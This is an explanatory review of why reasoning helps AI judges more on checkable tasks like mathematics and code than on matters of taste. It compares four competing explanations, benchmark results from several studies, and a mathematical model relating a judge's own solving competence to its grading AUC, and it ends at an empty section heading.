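# Why Reasoning Helps AI Judges More on Checkable Tasks than on Matters of Taste: The Competing Explanations

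## The pattern to be explained and four explanations of it

A judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to compare models, to filter training data and to supply the feedback that new models learn from. The usual reason for using judges, given in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), is that human raters apply subtle criteria but do not scale, and older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which an open-ended question often lacks. Since late 2024 developers have had reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. A reasoning judge does this before its verdict. The extra working helps a lot on some kinds of question and hardly at all on others, and researchers still disagree about why.

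### How judges work and how researchers score them

In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two candidate answers and names the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints a well-known prompt for this from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. The judge is told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, write a short explanation, and give a final verdict of A, B or a tie. An ordinary judge may therefore write a few sentences before its verdict, while a reasoning judge may write thousands of words.

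The order of the two answers can change a judge's verdict. Subramanian (2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev*) tested fourteen "decision models", which return a verdict without writing any text, and swapped the answers in every pair. On one benchmark, the swap changed 8–13% of the strongest models' verdicts and 39% of the weakest model's. Careful studies therefore test each pair in both orders.

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer and gives it a mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the judge analyses the answer step by step and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging suits collecting preferences, while pointwise judging suits work that needs an absolute mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the example of grading a student's solution.

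A reward model, which is similar to a judge, is trained to score answers as people would, and developers use it to train or rank other models. The standard kind gives each answer a single score, r. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and it models the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j as 1/(1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. A generative reward model writes an analysis before giving its score or choice, so it is much the same as a judge.

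Each test item has a label recording which answer counts as better, and a judge's accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the label. Guessing at random between two answers gets about 50%. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run the same model on the same items with reasoning switched on and then off. The reasoning gain is the accuracy with reasoning minus the accuracy without it. A judge that gets 82 out of 100 pairs right with reasoning and 70 without has a reasoning gain of 12 percentage points.

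### Where the labels come from

A task is verifiable if someone can mark an answer right or wrong by checking it against a known answer, a program or a proof. JudgeBench, a benchmark that appears throughout this literature, consists of verifiable tasks. Each item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding.

On a subjective task, the label is a human preference, and there is no correct answer to check it against. Some labels come from paid annotators and others from members of the public, as on the Arena website, where users compare two models' replies and vote. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in such data is the one somebody liked better and need not be correct. Both answers may be right, or both wrong.

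Whether a judging task is checkable or a matter of taste depends on the label the judge is scored against, not on whether the subject is mathematics, code or writing. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) scored judges on how often they matched developers' preferences about code, and did not test whether the code ran correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model built to be good at code, was set to high effort and matched the developers on only 53% of code edits, 58% of code completions and 66% of coding conversations.

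Many tasks are partially verifiable, meaning that one can check some qualities of an answer while others are matters of preference. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this mixture in 317 million real judgments, such as accepted answers on question sites, merged code and literary prizes. They compared how well three things predict people's choices: programs that check an answer, programs together with written criteria, and a model trained directly on the texts and choices. Even in mathematics, the programs and written criteria together missed 8–26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task, and in software they missed 8–28%.

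### What reasoning models learn from

A reasoning model gets most of its skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to each of many problems. A program extracts and checks each final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's solution on test cases. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, and the process repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems. Long, careful reasoning tends to produce correct answers, so the model learns to do more of it.

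None of this requires the model to judge anything. Zhang and colleagues observe that the leading open models learn to reason by solving verifiable problems, and that their developers do not explicitly optimise them for judging. These models are also trained on human preferences, with a reward model in place of the checking program, so they get some training on matters of taste, but their long chains of reasoning come mainly from problems with checkable answers.

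### A sum and two poems

Suppose a judge is comparing two answers to the question of what the prime numbers below 20 add up to. Answer A lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and gets 77. Answer B also includes 1 and gets 78. Both are tidy and confidently worded, and a judge that must reply at once could easily pick the wrong one. With time to think, the judge can settle the verdict by adding up the primes itself and seeing which answer matches, or by checking B line by line and noticing that 1 is not a prime.

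Now take two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which Lambert obtained from two chat models. One rhymes in couplets all the way through and ends on love and grace. The other rhymes only the second and fourth lines of each verse and plays on the fish's three-second memory. A judge with time to think can check that both poems are short, that both are about a goldfish and that the goldfish is cheerful. It can scan the metre. After that it has to decide whether regular rhyme counts for more than a good joke, and another thousand words of analysis may not bring it any closer to what a particular reader would choose. (They might. A patient reader does notice things in a poem that a hasty one misses, and some of the explanations below depend on this.)

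Li and colleagues similarly distinguish verdicts a judge can read off the text from those it must derive. Jev, a decision model that writes no text, came within about three points of the far more expensive GPT-6 on chat, safety and ordinary preference, but fell 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic. Jev and GPT-6 differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison only suggests where reasoning matters.

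### The pattern and the four accounts

When an AI judge reasons at length before giving its verdict, its accuracy rises most on mathematics and code. On most other tasks, including those whose labels record people's preferences, its accuracy rises much less, stays the same, or occasionally falls.

Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helped little on knowledge questions, which have correct answers, so the divide is not exactly between verifiable and subjective tasks. A good explanation should cover that case too.

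The **solving account** holds that judges work out their own answer and compare the candidates with it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) put this most plainly in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, arguing that a judge with no reference answer (a known or supposed correct answer) can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem. In their formal model, a judge's competence, the probability that it would answer correctly itself, limits how well it can grade. On this account, reasoning helps a judge exactly as much as it helps a solver, which is a lot with a sum, less with a fact that the model either remembers or does not, and not at all with a poem, which has no solution. Chen and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single answer, so the extension to poems goes beyond what they argue.

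If this is right, a correct reference answer should give a quick judge most of the benefit of reasoning, and a wrong one should mislead it. In Subramanian, eleven of the fourteen decision models scored 69–85% on JudgeBench unaided and 90–93% when they could see an answer written by GPT-5.6, which is about what GPT-5.6 scored with reasoning. This early result fits the explanation, but a reference answer would make judging easier whatever method the judge had been using.

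The **transfer account** attributes the pattern to training. RLVR teaches a model to check steps, catch mistakes and try again in domains where a program can reward it, and those habits improve judgment only in similar domains. More thinking about a poem could help, but the model has not learned how to do it. The account's characteristic prediction is that rewarding a model for good verdicts on open-ended answers should produce a gain from reasoning on the same test items.

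*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) reports a possible example of the reverse. RM-R1, a reasoning model trained further to be a judge, did worse on code than general reasoning models of similar size. The paper suggests that RM-R1's judge training contained too little code, but this is a guess based on comparing different models, and no experiment has tested it yet.

According to the **agreement-ceiling account**, people disagree about subjective answers, and this disagreement caps or shrinks the gain a benchmark can measure. Suppose that in every pair of stories 75% of readers prefer the same one, and that each label records the choice of one reader picked at random. A judge that picks the more popular story 70% of the time will match 60% of the labels. If it improves to 90%, it will match 70% of the labels, so a 20-point improvement raises its score by only 10 points. Even a judge that always picked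 the more popular story would match only 75%.

People do disagree. *MindTailor* (2026) cites the human figures from MT-Bench, where two people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when ties counted and 81% when they did not. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that people's own choices are also inconsistent, especially on harder items. AI judges can miss this variety. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models 55% of the time, with wide differences between readers, while a judge preferred them in 59 of 60 pairs. Such a judge has its own bias, in addition to any effect of the ceiling. If this account is right, the gain from reasoning should grow as readers agree more about which item in a pair is better.

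**The benchmark account.** Benchmark builders want labels that nobody can dispute, so they favour items with a known answer. A gain on subjective items may therefore go unseen because there are too few good ones. With 50 pairs of poems, sampling error alone can move an accuracy of 70% by six or seven points in either direction, enough to hide a real gain of five points. If this account is right, a larger and better set of subjective items should reveal a gain in existing judges without new training.

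*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It used judges to train other models on tasks without correct answers, instead of scoring the judges on a fixed test. Reasoning judges produced better models than non-reasoning judges. But a "gold-standard" judge decided which models were better, and the advantage depended on training the reasoning judges on that same judge's reasoning. The transfer account would explain this dependence at least as well.

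| Account | Why the gain is small on subjective tasks | Prediction of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Solving | There is no answer to work out and compare | A correct reference answer largely replaces reasoning; a wrong one misleads the judge |
| Transfer | RLVR never rewarded this kind of thinking | Training on open-ended judgments creates a gain on the same items |
| Agreement-ceiling | Labels disagree with one another, which shrinks any improvement | The gain grows with the share of people who agree on an item |
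| Benchmark | Tests contain too few good subjective items | More and better items reveal a gain in existing judges |

Under the solving and transfer accounts, reasoning actually helps less in judging poems, while under the agreement-ceiling and benchmark accounts, it may help more than the scores show. All four accounts can be true at once, and they probably are for the goldfish poems, because there is nothing to solve, RLVR offered little practice, readers differ, and few benchmarks contain many poems. Their effects can also compound. If weak transfer cuts a possible 20-point gain to 10 points and disagreement among readers halves that, a test will show a gain of 5 points, and a small test may show none. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the gap each account explains.

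### Evidence that can tell them apart

Running one model with and without reasoning measures the gap cleanly but does little to identify its cause, since all four accounts predict a gap. Comparing a judge's verdicts with its own attempts at the same questions gives evidence about the solving account. But easy questions are easy both to solve and to judge, so accuracy on the two tasks will be correlated even if the judge never solves anything while judging. Experiments that supply a reference answer, or swap in a wrong one, avoid this problem because they keep the question the same and change only the judge's information.

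The most informative experiments for the transfer account vary the judge's training and keep the test fixed. Labels from several people on the same item show how much their disagreement limits the accuracy a judge can reach. Audits of existing benchmarks can show whether subjective items are scarce or badly chosen, but only new tests on writing and conversation can show whether reasoning gives a gain that those benchmarks missed.

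Rubrics, which break a judgment into separate criteria, and partially verifiable tasks allow a finer comparison, because one answer has both checkable qualities and qualities that are matters of taste. According to the solving account, the gain from reasoning comes from the checkable part. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, more reasoning effort improved judges on most measures but generally made them worse at deciding whether a step was feasible. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that feasibility may be more subjective than the other measures.

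## Comparing the same judge with and without reasoning

The most direct measurements of the reasoning gain come from hybrid models, which reason at length or answer quickly depending on a setting. Zhang and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open hybrid models from Alibaba, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tested each on JudgeBench and on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two broader collections of answer pairs that also cover safety. They gave the same instructions in both modes, except that the non-reasoning judge had to keep its explanation short.

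### Qwen3 with reasoning on and off

Across the three benchmarks combined, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B judge and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models have less to gain because they already judge well without reasoning. The smallest judge did gain most, but the 8B judge gained slightly more than the 4B one, so the gain does not shrink steadily with size.

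The differences between subjects are clearer. On all three benchmarks the largest gains came in mathematics and code. Gains on safety and knowledge were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy there.

Zhang and colleagues then read individual verdicts and describe three patterns, each with an example.

- **Reasoning helps when the verdict needs checking.** One JudgeBench item turns on counting the factors of 7 in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, which makes eight. Answer B missed the extra one. The quick judge preferred B anyway for its detailed explanations, while the reasoning judge did the sum and chose A.
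- **Reasoning is redundant when the right choice is plain.** One answer attributes the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly in both modes.
- **Reasoning hurts when it brings in things that do not matter.** On a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the quick judge chose the right answer. The reasoning judge criticised that answer for several side issues, such as how well it explained the choice of tuning fork, and chose the other.

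The tuning-fork example has another possible reading. During its analysis the reasoning judge decided that the correct option was I, and it marked down the answer that had chosen D, which was the correct one. It may simply have solved the question, got it wrong and graded accordingly, as the solving account would predict. (The quick judge was hardly a model of care either. It called D, G and I all correct and liked the winning answer partly for its detail.)

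Cases like this are common enough to affect the totals. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide, item by item, whether a judge should reason. With a pair of Llama models, never reasoning scored 67.3%, always reasoning scored 79.9%, and following the network's choices scored up to 80.9% while using fewer tokens (words or pieces of words). The small gain over always reasoning could only come from items on which the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong. The Qwen3 judges could not pick out such items themselves. When allowed to decide whether to reason, they chose to do so more than 99% of the time.

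*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each category of RewardBench. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each judged every pair of answers in both orders. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and then with reasoning. The "Reasoning" category consists of mathematics and code.

| Qwen3 judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
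|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Jayarao and colleagues write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap, but mathematics and code gained more at every size.

Easy items explain part of this table. The 4B judge gained only one point on Chat, where it already scored 95%. One way to adjust for this is to measure the share of errors that reasoning removed. For the 4B judge, reasoning removed 83% of errors in mathematics and code, 47% in Chat Hard, and about a fifth in both Chat and Safety, so mathematics and code are still well ahead. A high starting score also cannot explain the safety result for the 1.7B judge, which could have gained 28 points but gained 0.1.

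Most of the Chat Hard category comes from LLMBar, a test in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other departs from it, often while looking more polished. A careful reader can check which answer follows the instruction, so the gain on Chat Hard doesn't show that reasoning helps on matters of taste.

The benefit of reasoning depends on how the judge uses the extra computation. When Jayarao and colleagues combined several quick verdicts from the 4B judge, using three times the computation of a single one, its accuracy on mathematics and code rose only from 77.1% to 77.8%. Reasoning used about two and a half times the computation of a single quick verdict and reached 96.1%.

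*Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of answers about images, comes closer to measuring taste. It switched reasoning on and off inside InternVL3.5, an open model that reads both images and text, and also compared two versions of Qwen3-VL. In both families, the gain was larger on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended answers. The 8B judges improved on open-ended answers too, while larger judges gained little overall. This result counts against any version of the four accounts that predicts no gain at all on open-ended work, although open-ended answers about a picture can still contain plain mistakes that a judge can catch.

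Legal answers also mix statements that can be looked up with matters of judgment. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a Chinese-language test of preferences between legal answers, found that judges were usually more accurate when they reasoned, and that no single language was consistently better for reasoning.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Many reasoning models have no switch for turning reasoning off, so researchers compare them with an ordinary model from the same family. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares four such pairs. The table again gives accuracy in per cent, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model.

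| Pair | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HelpSteer2 pairs | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 84.2 → 80.5 | 78.2 → 73.6 | 76.5 → 79.0 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 89.3 → 91.1 | 60.4 → 79.8 | 71.1 → 76.5 | 67.7 → 79.3 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.9 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 72.8 → 78.1 | 59.3 → 83.1 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
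| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.0 → 92.9 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 75.9 → 77.9 | 64.6 → 77.6 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

On RewardBench, all four ordinary models scored 89% or 90%, so reasoning could add at most 11 points, and it added between one and four. JudgeBench left more room for improvement, and QwQ-32B beat its ordinary counterpart there by 19 points. In general, the better the ordinary model did, the less its reasoning counterpart improved on it. Huang and colleagues also report that the improvement was greater in mathematics and code than elsewhere.

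DeepSeek-R1 did worse on JudgeBench than DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest score of all eight models at 84.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to knowledge questions, which make up half of JudgeBench, and suggest that R1's training made it more likely to invent facts, though they did not test this. This explanation would fit the weak results that Zhang and colleagues found for knowledge, since a judge that gets a fact wrong can still reject the correct answer after long reasoning. But R1 also lost almost five points on the HelpSteer2 pairs, where knowledge is only one of several considerations, so invented facts may not fully explain its lower scores.

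The HelpSteer2 pairs are the closest thing in this study to a subjective task. They come from a collection of answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and other qualities. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the answer with the better overall rating was worse on one quality. The three Qwen model pairs gained between two and five points on this task, compared with between three and nineteen on JudgeBench. This is a milder form of the usual pattern, since reasoning still helped on human ratings but helped less. However, correctness is one of the rated qualities, and reasoning may have helped mainly with that.

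On BiasBench, however, which tests whether a judge falls for superficial qualities such as length or concrete-sounding detail, every reasoning model did worse than its ordinary counterpart. Huang and colleagues think that a reasoning judge works systematically through its standards, so it gives too high a mark to an answer written to look good on them. Asking the judge to write an evaluation plan first, a method called PlanJudge, removed most of this weakness. The reasoning models did better than their counterparts on LLMBar, where the worse answer clearly departs from the instruction. The BiasBench scores are consistent with a test of 80 pairs. If there were 80, the two smaller drops amount to three or four pairs and could be chance, while DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost 13 and 12 pairs.

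Disagreement among readers can shrink a gain and a small benchmark can hide one, but neither would turn a real improvement into repeated losses of that size. So reasoning seems to make the judge's verdict worse on some items.

*CodeJudgeBench* shows how large the difference can be on code. Its 5,352 pairs are based on programming contest problems, and each contains one response that passes a check and one that fails. Ordinary judges averaged below 60%, even those trained specially for judging, while reasoning judges averaged between 63% and 82%. The general-purpose judges had instructions to write their own solution before comparing the candidates, so the ordinary models among them also attempted the problem, but they still did little better than guessing. Most of these comparisons are between unrelated models. The closest to a matched pair are Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at 57%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B,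 at 68%, which both descend from Qwen2.5.

### Quick verdicts with the answer in view

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested sixteen small judges, thirteen of which could give a verdict either within 10 tokens or after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. The quick verdicts were more accurate for eight of the thirteen on mathematics, while the verdicts after reasoning were more accurate for eight of the thirteen on what the study calls general tasks.

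Some of the differences are large. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose with reasoning from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

However, the prompt gave these judges the "ground truth answer" along with the question and a student model's answer, and told them to compare the final answers and ignore the steps. A judge that already has the figure 77 only needs to look for it at the end of the student's work, without adding up the primes, and a long analysis gives it more chances to go wrong. Laddha and colleagues describe this happening with Qwen2.5-3B, which followed the student's plausible working, lost track and reached the wrong verdict.

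The result therefore does not contradict the gains on mathematics in the other studies, where judges had no reference answer. It agrees with Subramanian's finding that quick judges do very well once they can see a good answer. It provides little evidence about how judges work without a reference answer, a harder task that Laddha and colleagues leave to future work.

The three general tasks were not subjective either, since all were multiple-choice tests with known answers. They covered ambiguous pronouns, popular misconceptions and the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. It is unclear why reasoning would help a judge compare the student's letter with the correct one. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55% on the everyday scenes, even though it was given the right answer. Perhaps small judges could not find the student's final choice in a long reply, or gave their own opinion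 instead. The labels may also contain mistakes, because a program made them by extracting each student's answer. The best judges of several sizes all scored between 79% and 80% on the everyday scenes, with or without reasoning, which would be surprising if the labels were right.

In a less prominent part of the study that has more to do with taste, Laddha and colleagues had the judges mark conversations and summaries from 1 to 5. They then measured how closely each judge's ranking matched a reference ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On 80 conversations with reference marks from two larger language models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.22 and its reasoning version scored 0.57. On 1,600 summaries rated by human experts, Phi-4 scored 0.52 and its reasoning version scored 0.48. Phi-4-mini and its reasoning version showed the same pattern, so in both pairs the reasoning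 version agreed more with other models but less with people.

### What else changes with the switch

A reasoning model differs from its ordinary counterpart in its training as well as in how long it thinks. Both differences may contribute to QwQ-32B's 19-point lead on JudgeBench and to the gap between the two versions of Phi-4. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 reduce this problem because both modes use the same parameters. But the model learned during training how to behave in each mode, so comparing the modes measures the effect of those learned habits along with that of the extra thinking.

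Turning reasoning off also doesn't always remove it completely. Zhang and colleagues' quick judges still wrote a short explanation, and even that can affect their verdicts. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* told judges to give only a verdict, most of them became less consistent. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) is named after the tendency of some models to keep reasoning in their visible answer after a user turns thinking mode off. One of the models it examined was Qwen3-4B, which both Zhang and colleagues and Jayarao and colleagues used as a judge. If the quick judges were doing some reasoning, the measured gains understate the full effect of reasoning.

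The amount of reasoning a model does when reasoning is switched on varies widely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models and found that their average reasoning ran from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Switching reasoning on barely changed how much the five agreed with one another overall. More reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate, even in mathematics. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same 84% agreement on whether a proof should pass with about 2,400 tokens of reasoning as with about 10,400. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. *OSWorld-Pro* found that judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a tight limit cuts the reasoning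 off before it is finished.

The amount of reasoning also varies with the subject, which complicates the comparison between checkable tasks and matters of taste. For the 4B judge in Jayarao and colleagues' study, reasoning took about 2.5 times as much computation as a quick verdict on mathematics and code, but only 1.5 times as much on Chat and Safety. Judges gained least on the subjects where they did the least extra reasoning. They may have stopped early because there was nothing more to work out, or because nobody had trained them to keep going. Neither Jayarao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this by holding the length of reasoning equal across subjects.

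## A mathematical model of a judge that grades by solving

Chen and colleagues turned the solving account into a formula that uses a judge's competence to predict how well it can grade without a reference answer. They call such a judge a latent solver, because it may work out its own answer without writing it down.

### What AUC measures

The formula predicts the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Scores that carry no information give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that always rank correct answers above wrong ones give 1. A judge that tends to prefer wrong answers has an AUC below 0.5. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition to test whether a model's confidence reveals which of its answers are right.

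When both answers address the same question, this is pairwise judging. If a judge picks the higher-scoring answer and breaks ties at random, its accuracy equals its AUC. On JudgeBench, for example, a judge whose AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.80 when it reasons has a reasoning gain of 20 percentage points.

### From solving to grading

The latent-solver model makes three assumptions about a question with k possible answers, one of them correct.

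1. The judge forms its own answer, Z, which is correct with probability c. This c is the judge's competence.
2. Its verdict depends only on whether Z matches the candidate's answer, Y. The score is 1 if Z = Y and 0 otherwise.
3. When the judge is wrong, Z is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, whatever mistake the candidate made. Each has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

A correct candidate wins approval whenever the judge also has the correct answer, which happens with probability c. A wrong candidate wins approval only if the judge happens to make the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). With only two possible scores, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between these two approval rates:

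AUC = 1/2 + [c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]/2 = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a judge with a competence of 0.40 approves 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.60. If reasoning raises its competence to 0.70, the judge approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and its AUC rises to 0.80.

Free-text questions have so many possible answers that two independent wrong answers almost never match. As k grows, the formula approaches (1 + c)/2, and the same improvement in competence raises the AUC from 0.70 to 0.85. In this limit, a harder question makes the judge reject more correct answers but does not make it accept more wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found this pattern in fifteen judges across three domains.

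### Why a competent judge can still fail

The AUC exceeds one half only if c is greater than 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing. With four options, a judge must solve more than 25% of the questions for its verdicts to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance.

Passing that threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because the third assumption is optimistic. Some mistakes are more tempting than others, and language models trained on similar text tend to make the same ones. Let ρ be the chance that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate. The formula becomes

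AUC = (1 + c − ρ)/2

and the judge now needs c to be greater than ρ. In the worst case, the judge repeats the candidate's mistake every time it is wrong. Then ρ = 1 − c and the AUC is simply c, so a judge that solves 40% of four-option questions does worse than a coin toss.

A realistic value lies somewhere between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against the one third expected by chance. With that figure, the judge with a competence of 0.40 has an AUC of 0.52 instead of 0.60, and the judge with a competence of 0.70 has 0.76 instead of 0.80. The threshold rises from 25% to 37.5%. (Even this flatters the judge, since it is probably wrong more often than usual on questions that the candidate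 got wrong.)

The benefit of reasoning is now 24 points instead of 20, because solving more problems also removes shared mistakes. This holds only if the remaining mistakes are no more alike than before, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same among judges on RewardBench. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and an open one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

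Reasoning training may increase this overlap. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after this training. The training made the models much better at solving problems and better at judging answers from other model families, but it also made them more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other Qwen3 models.

However, choosing a judge from another model family may not reduce shared mistakes by much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers to infer whether models accepted a claim from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. Two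 models that are each often wrong will share many errors even if their errors are uncorrelated.

### How difficulty can pass for discernment

A judge can also get a high AUC without reading the answers, by giving high marks to every answer to an easy question and low marks to every answer to a hard one. Most answers to easy questions are correct, so correct answers will tend to have higher marks.

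Zhou and colleagues give an example of two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. Across the twenty answers the AUC is 0.9, which looks excellent, but within each question the AUC is 0.5 because every score is the same.

The two figures fit together through a formula in Bulut (2026), *It's the Problem, Not the Path*:

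pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions)

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, it is 18 out of 100. The other 82 pairs compare answers to different questions, and the correct answer has the higher score in 81 of them.

This happens with real data too. Bulut found that a score based only on a problem's difficulty, ignoring the attempt itself, reached an AUC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1. He also rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after its first few words, and it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within them. Testing a judge by pooling marks from many questions carries the same risk, although neither of these methods was a judge.

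Comparing correct answers only with wrong answers to the same question avoids this problem. Pairwise benchmarks do this by design, so the problem does not affect the reasoning gains measured on them.

### What Chen and colleagues measured

Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a system that improves an AI agent by rewriting its instructions and keeping the rewrites that score well. They wanted to know whether a judge could replace the automatic checker that normally does the scoring. They recorded the judge's marks but didn't let the marks influence the system. The main judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and the agent was the smaller Claude Haiku. The questions covered research mathematics, general facts and graduate-level science (from the GPQA-Diamond test). They measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself.

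The formula gives an upper limit here, because random noise in the marks and additional shared mistakes both push the measured AUC down.

| Questions | Judge | Possible answers | Competence | Limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Facts | Sonnet | Free text | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Facts | Haiku | Free text | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
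| Graduate science | Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| Graduate science | Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

In research mathematics, Sonnet scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its verdicts were no better than chance. Its verdicts on facts and graduate science were usable. On facts, its pooled AUC was 0.855, but comparing answers within each question lowered this by 0.12 by removing the effect of question difficulty. The same correction was not possible for science because the agent answered each question only once.

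Haiku exceeded the limit on graduate science. Difficulty may have inflated its pooled score. Seeing a candidate answer may also have made it more competent at grading than at solving. Chen and colleagues suggest that a grading competence of 0.66 would explain the result, but their formula requires about 0.69.

On factual questions, Haiku answered more correctly than Sonnet did but was clearly the worse judge. Its AUC of 0.634 almost equals its competence of 0.633, as the formula predicts for a judge that repeats the candidate's mistake every time it is wrong. This explanation is plausible because Haiku also wrote the candidate answers, but noisy marks could also have lowered its AUC.

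Four more judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. In mathematics they solved 8–21% of the questions and had AUCs of 0.31–0.57, while on facts they solved 33–80% and had AUCs of 0.67–0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of the graduate science questions and had an AUC of 0.76, but in mathematics it solved 8% and had an AUC of 0.31. Two smaller judges solved 37% and 42% of the science questions, well above the 25% threshold, and still graded at chance. Four of the twelve results exceed the formula's limit. However, all twelve are pooled, and a correction as large as Sonnet's would bring two of those four, the ones on facts, back under the limit.

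Competence is hard to measure. Sonnet scored 84% on the science questions it finished answering, but 62.6% when unfinished attempts counted as failures. Reasoning models tend to run out of space on problems they cannot solve, so leaving out unfinished attempts overstates their competence.

These results fit the latent-solver model, but they are weak evidence that judges grade by solving, because a judge that used some other method badly would also stay below the upper limit.

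### When checking is easier than solving

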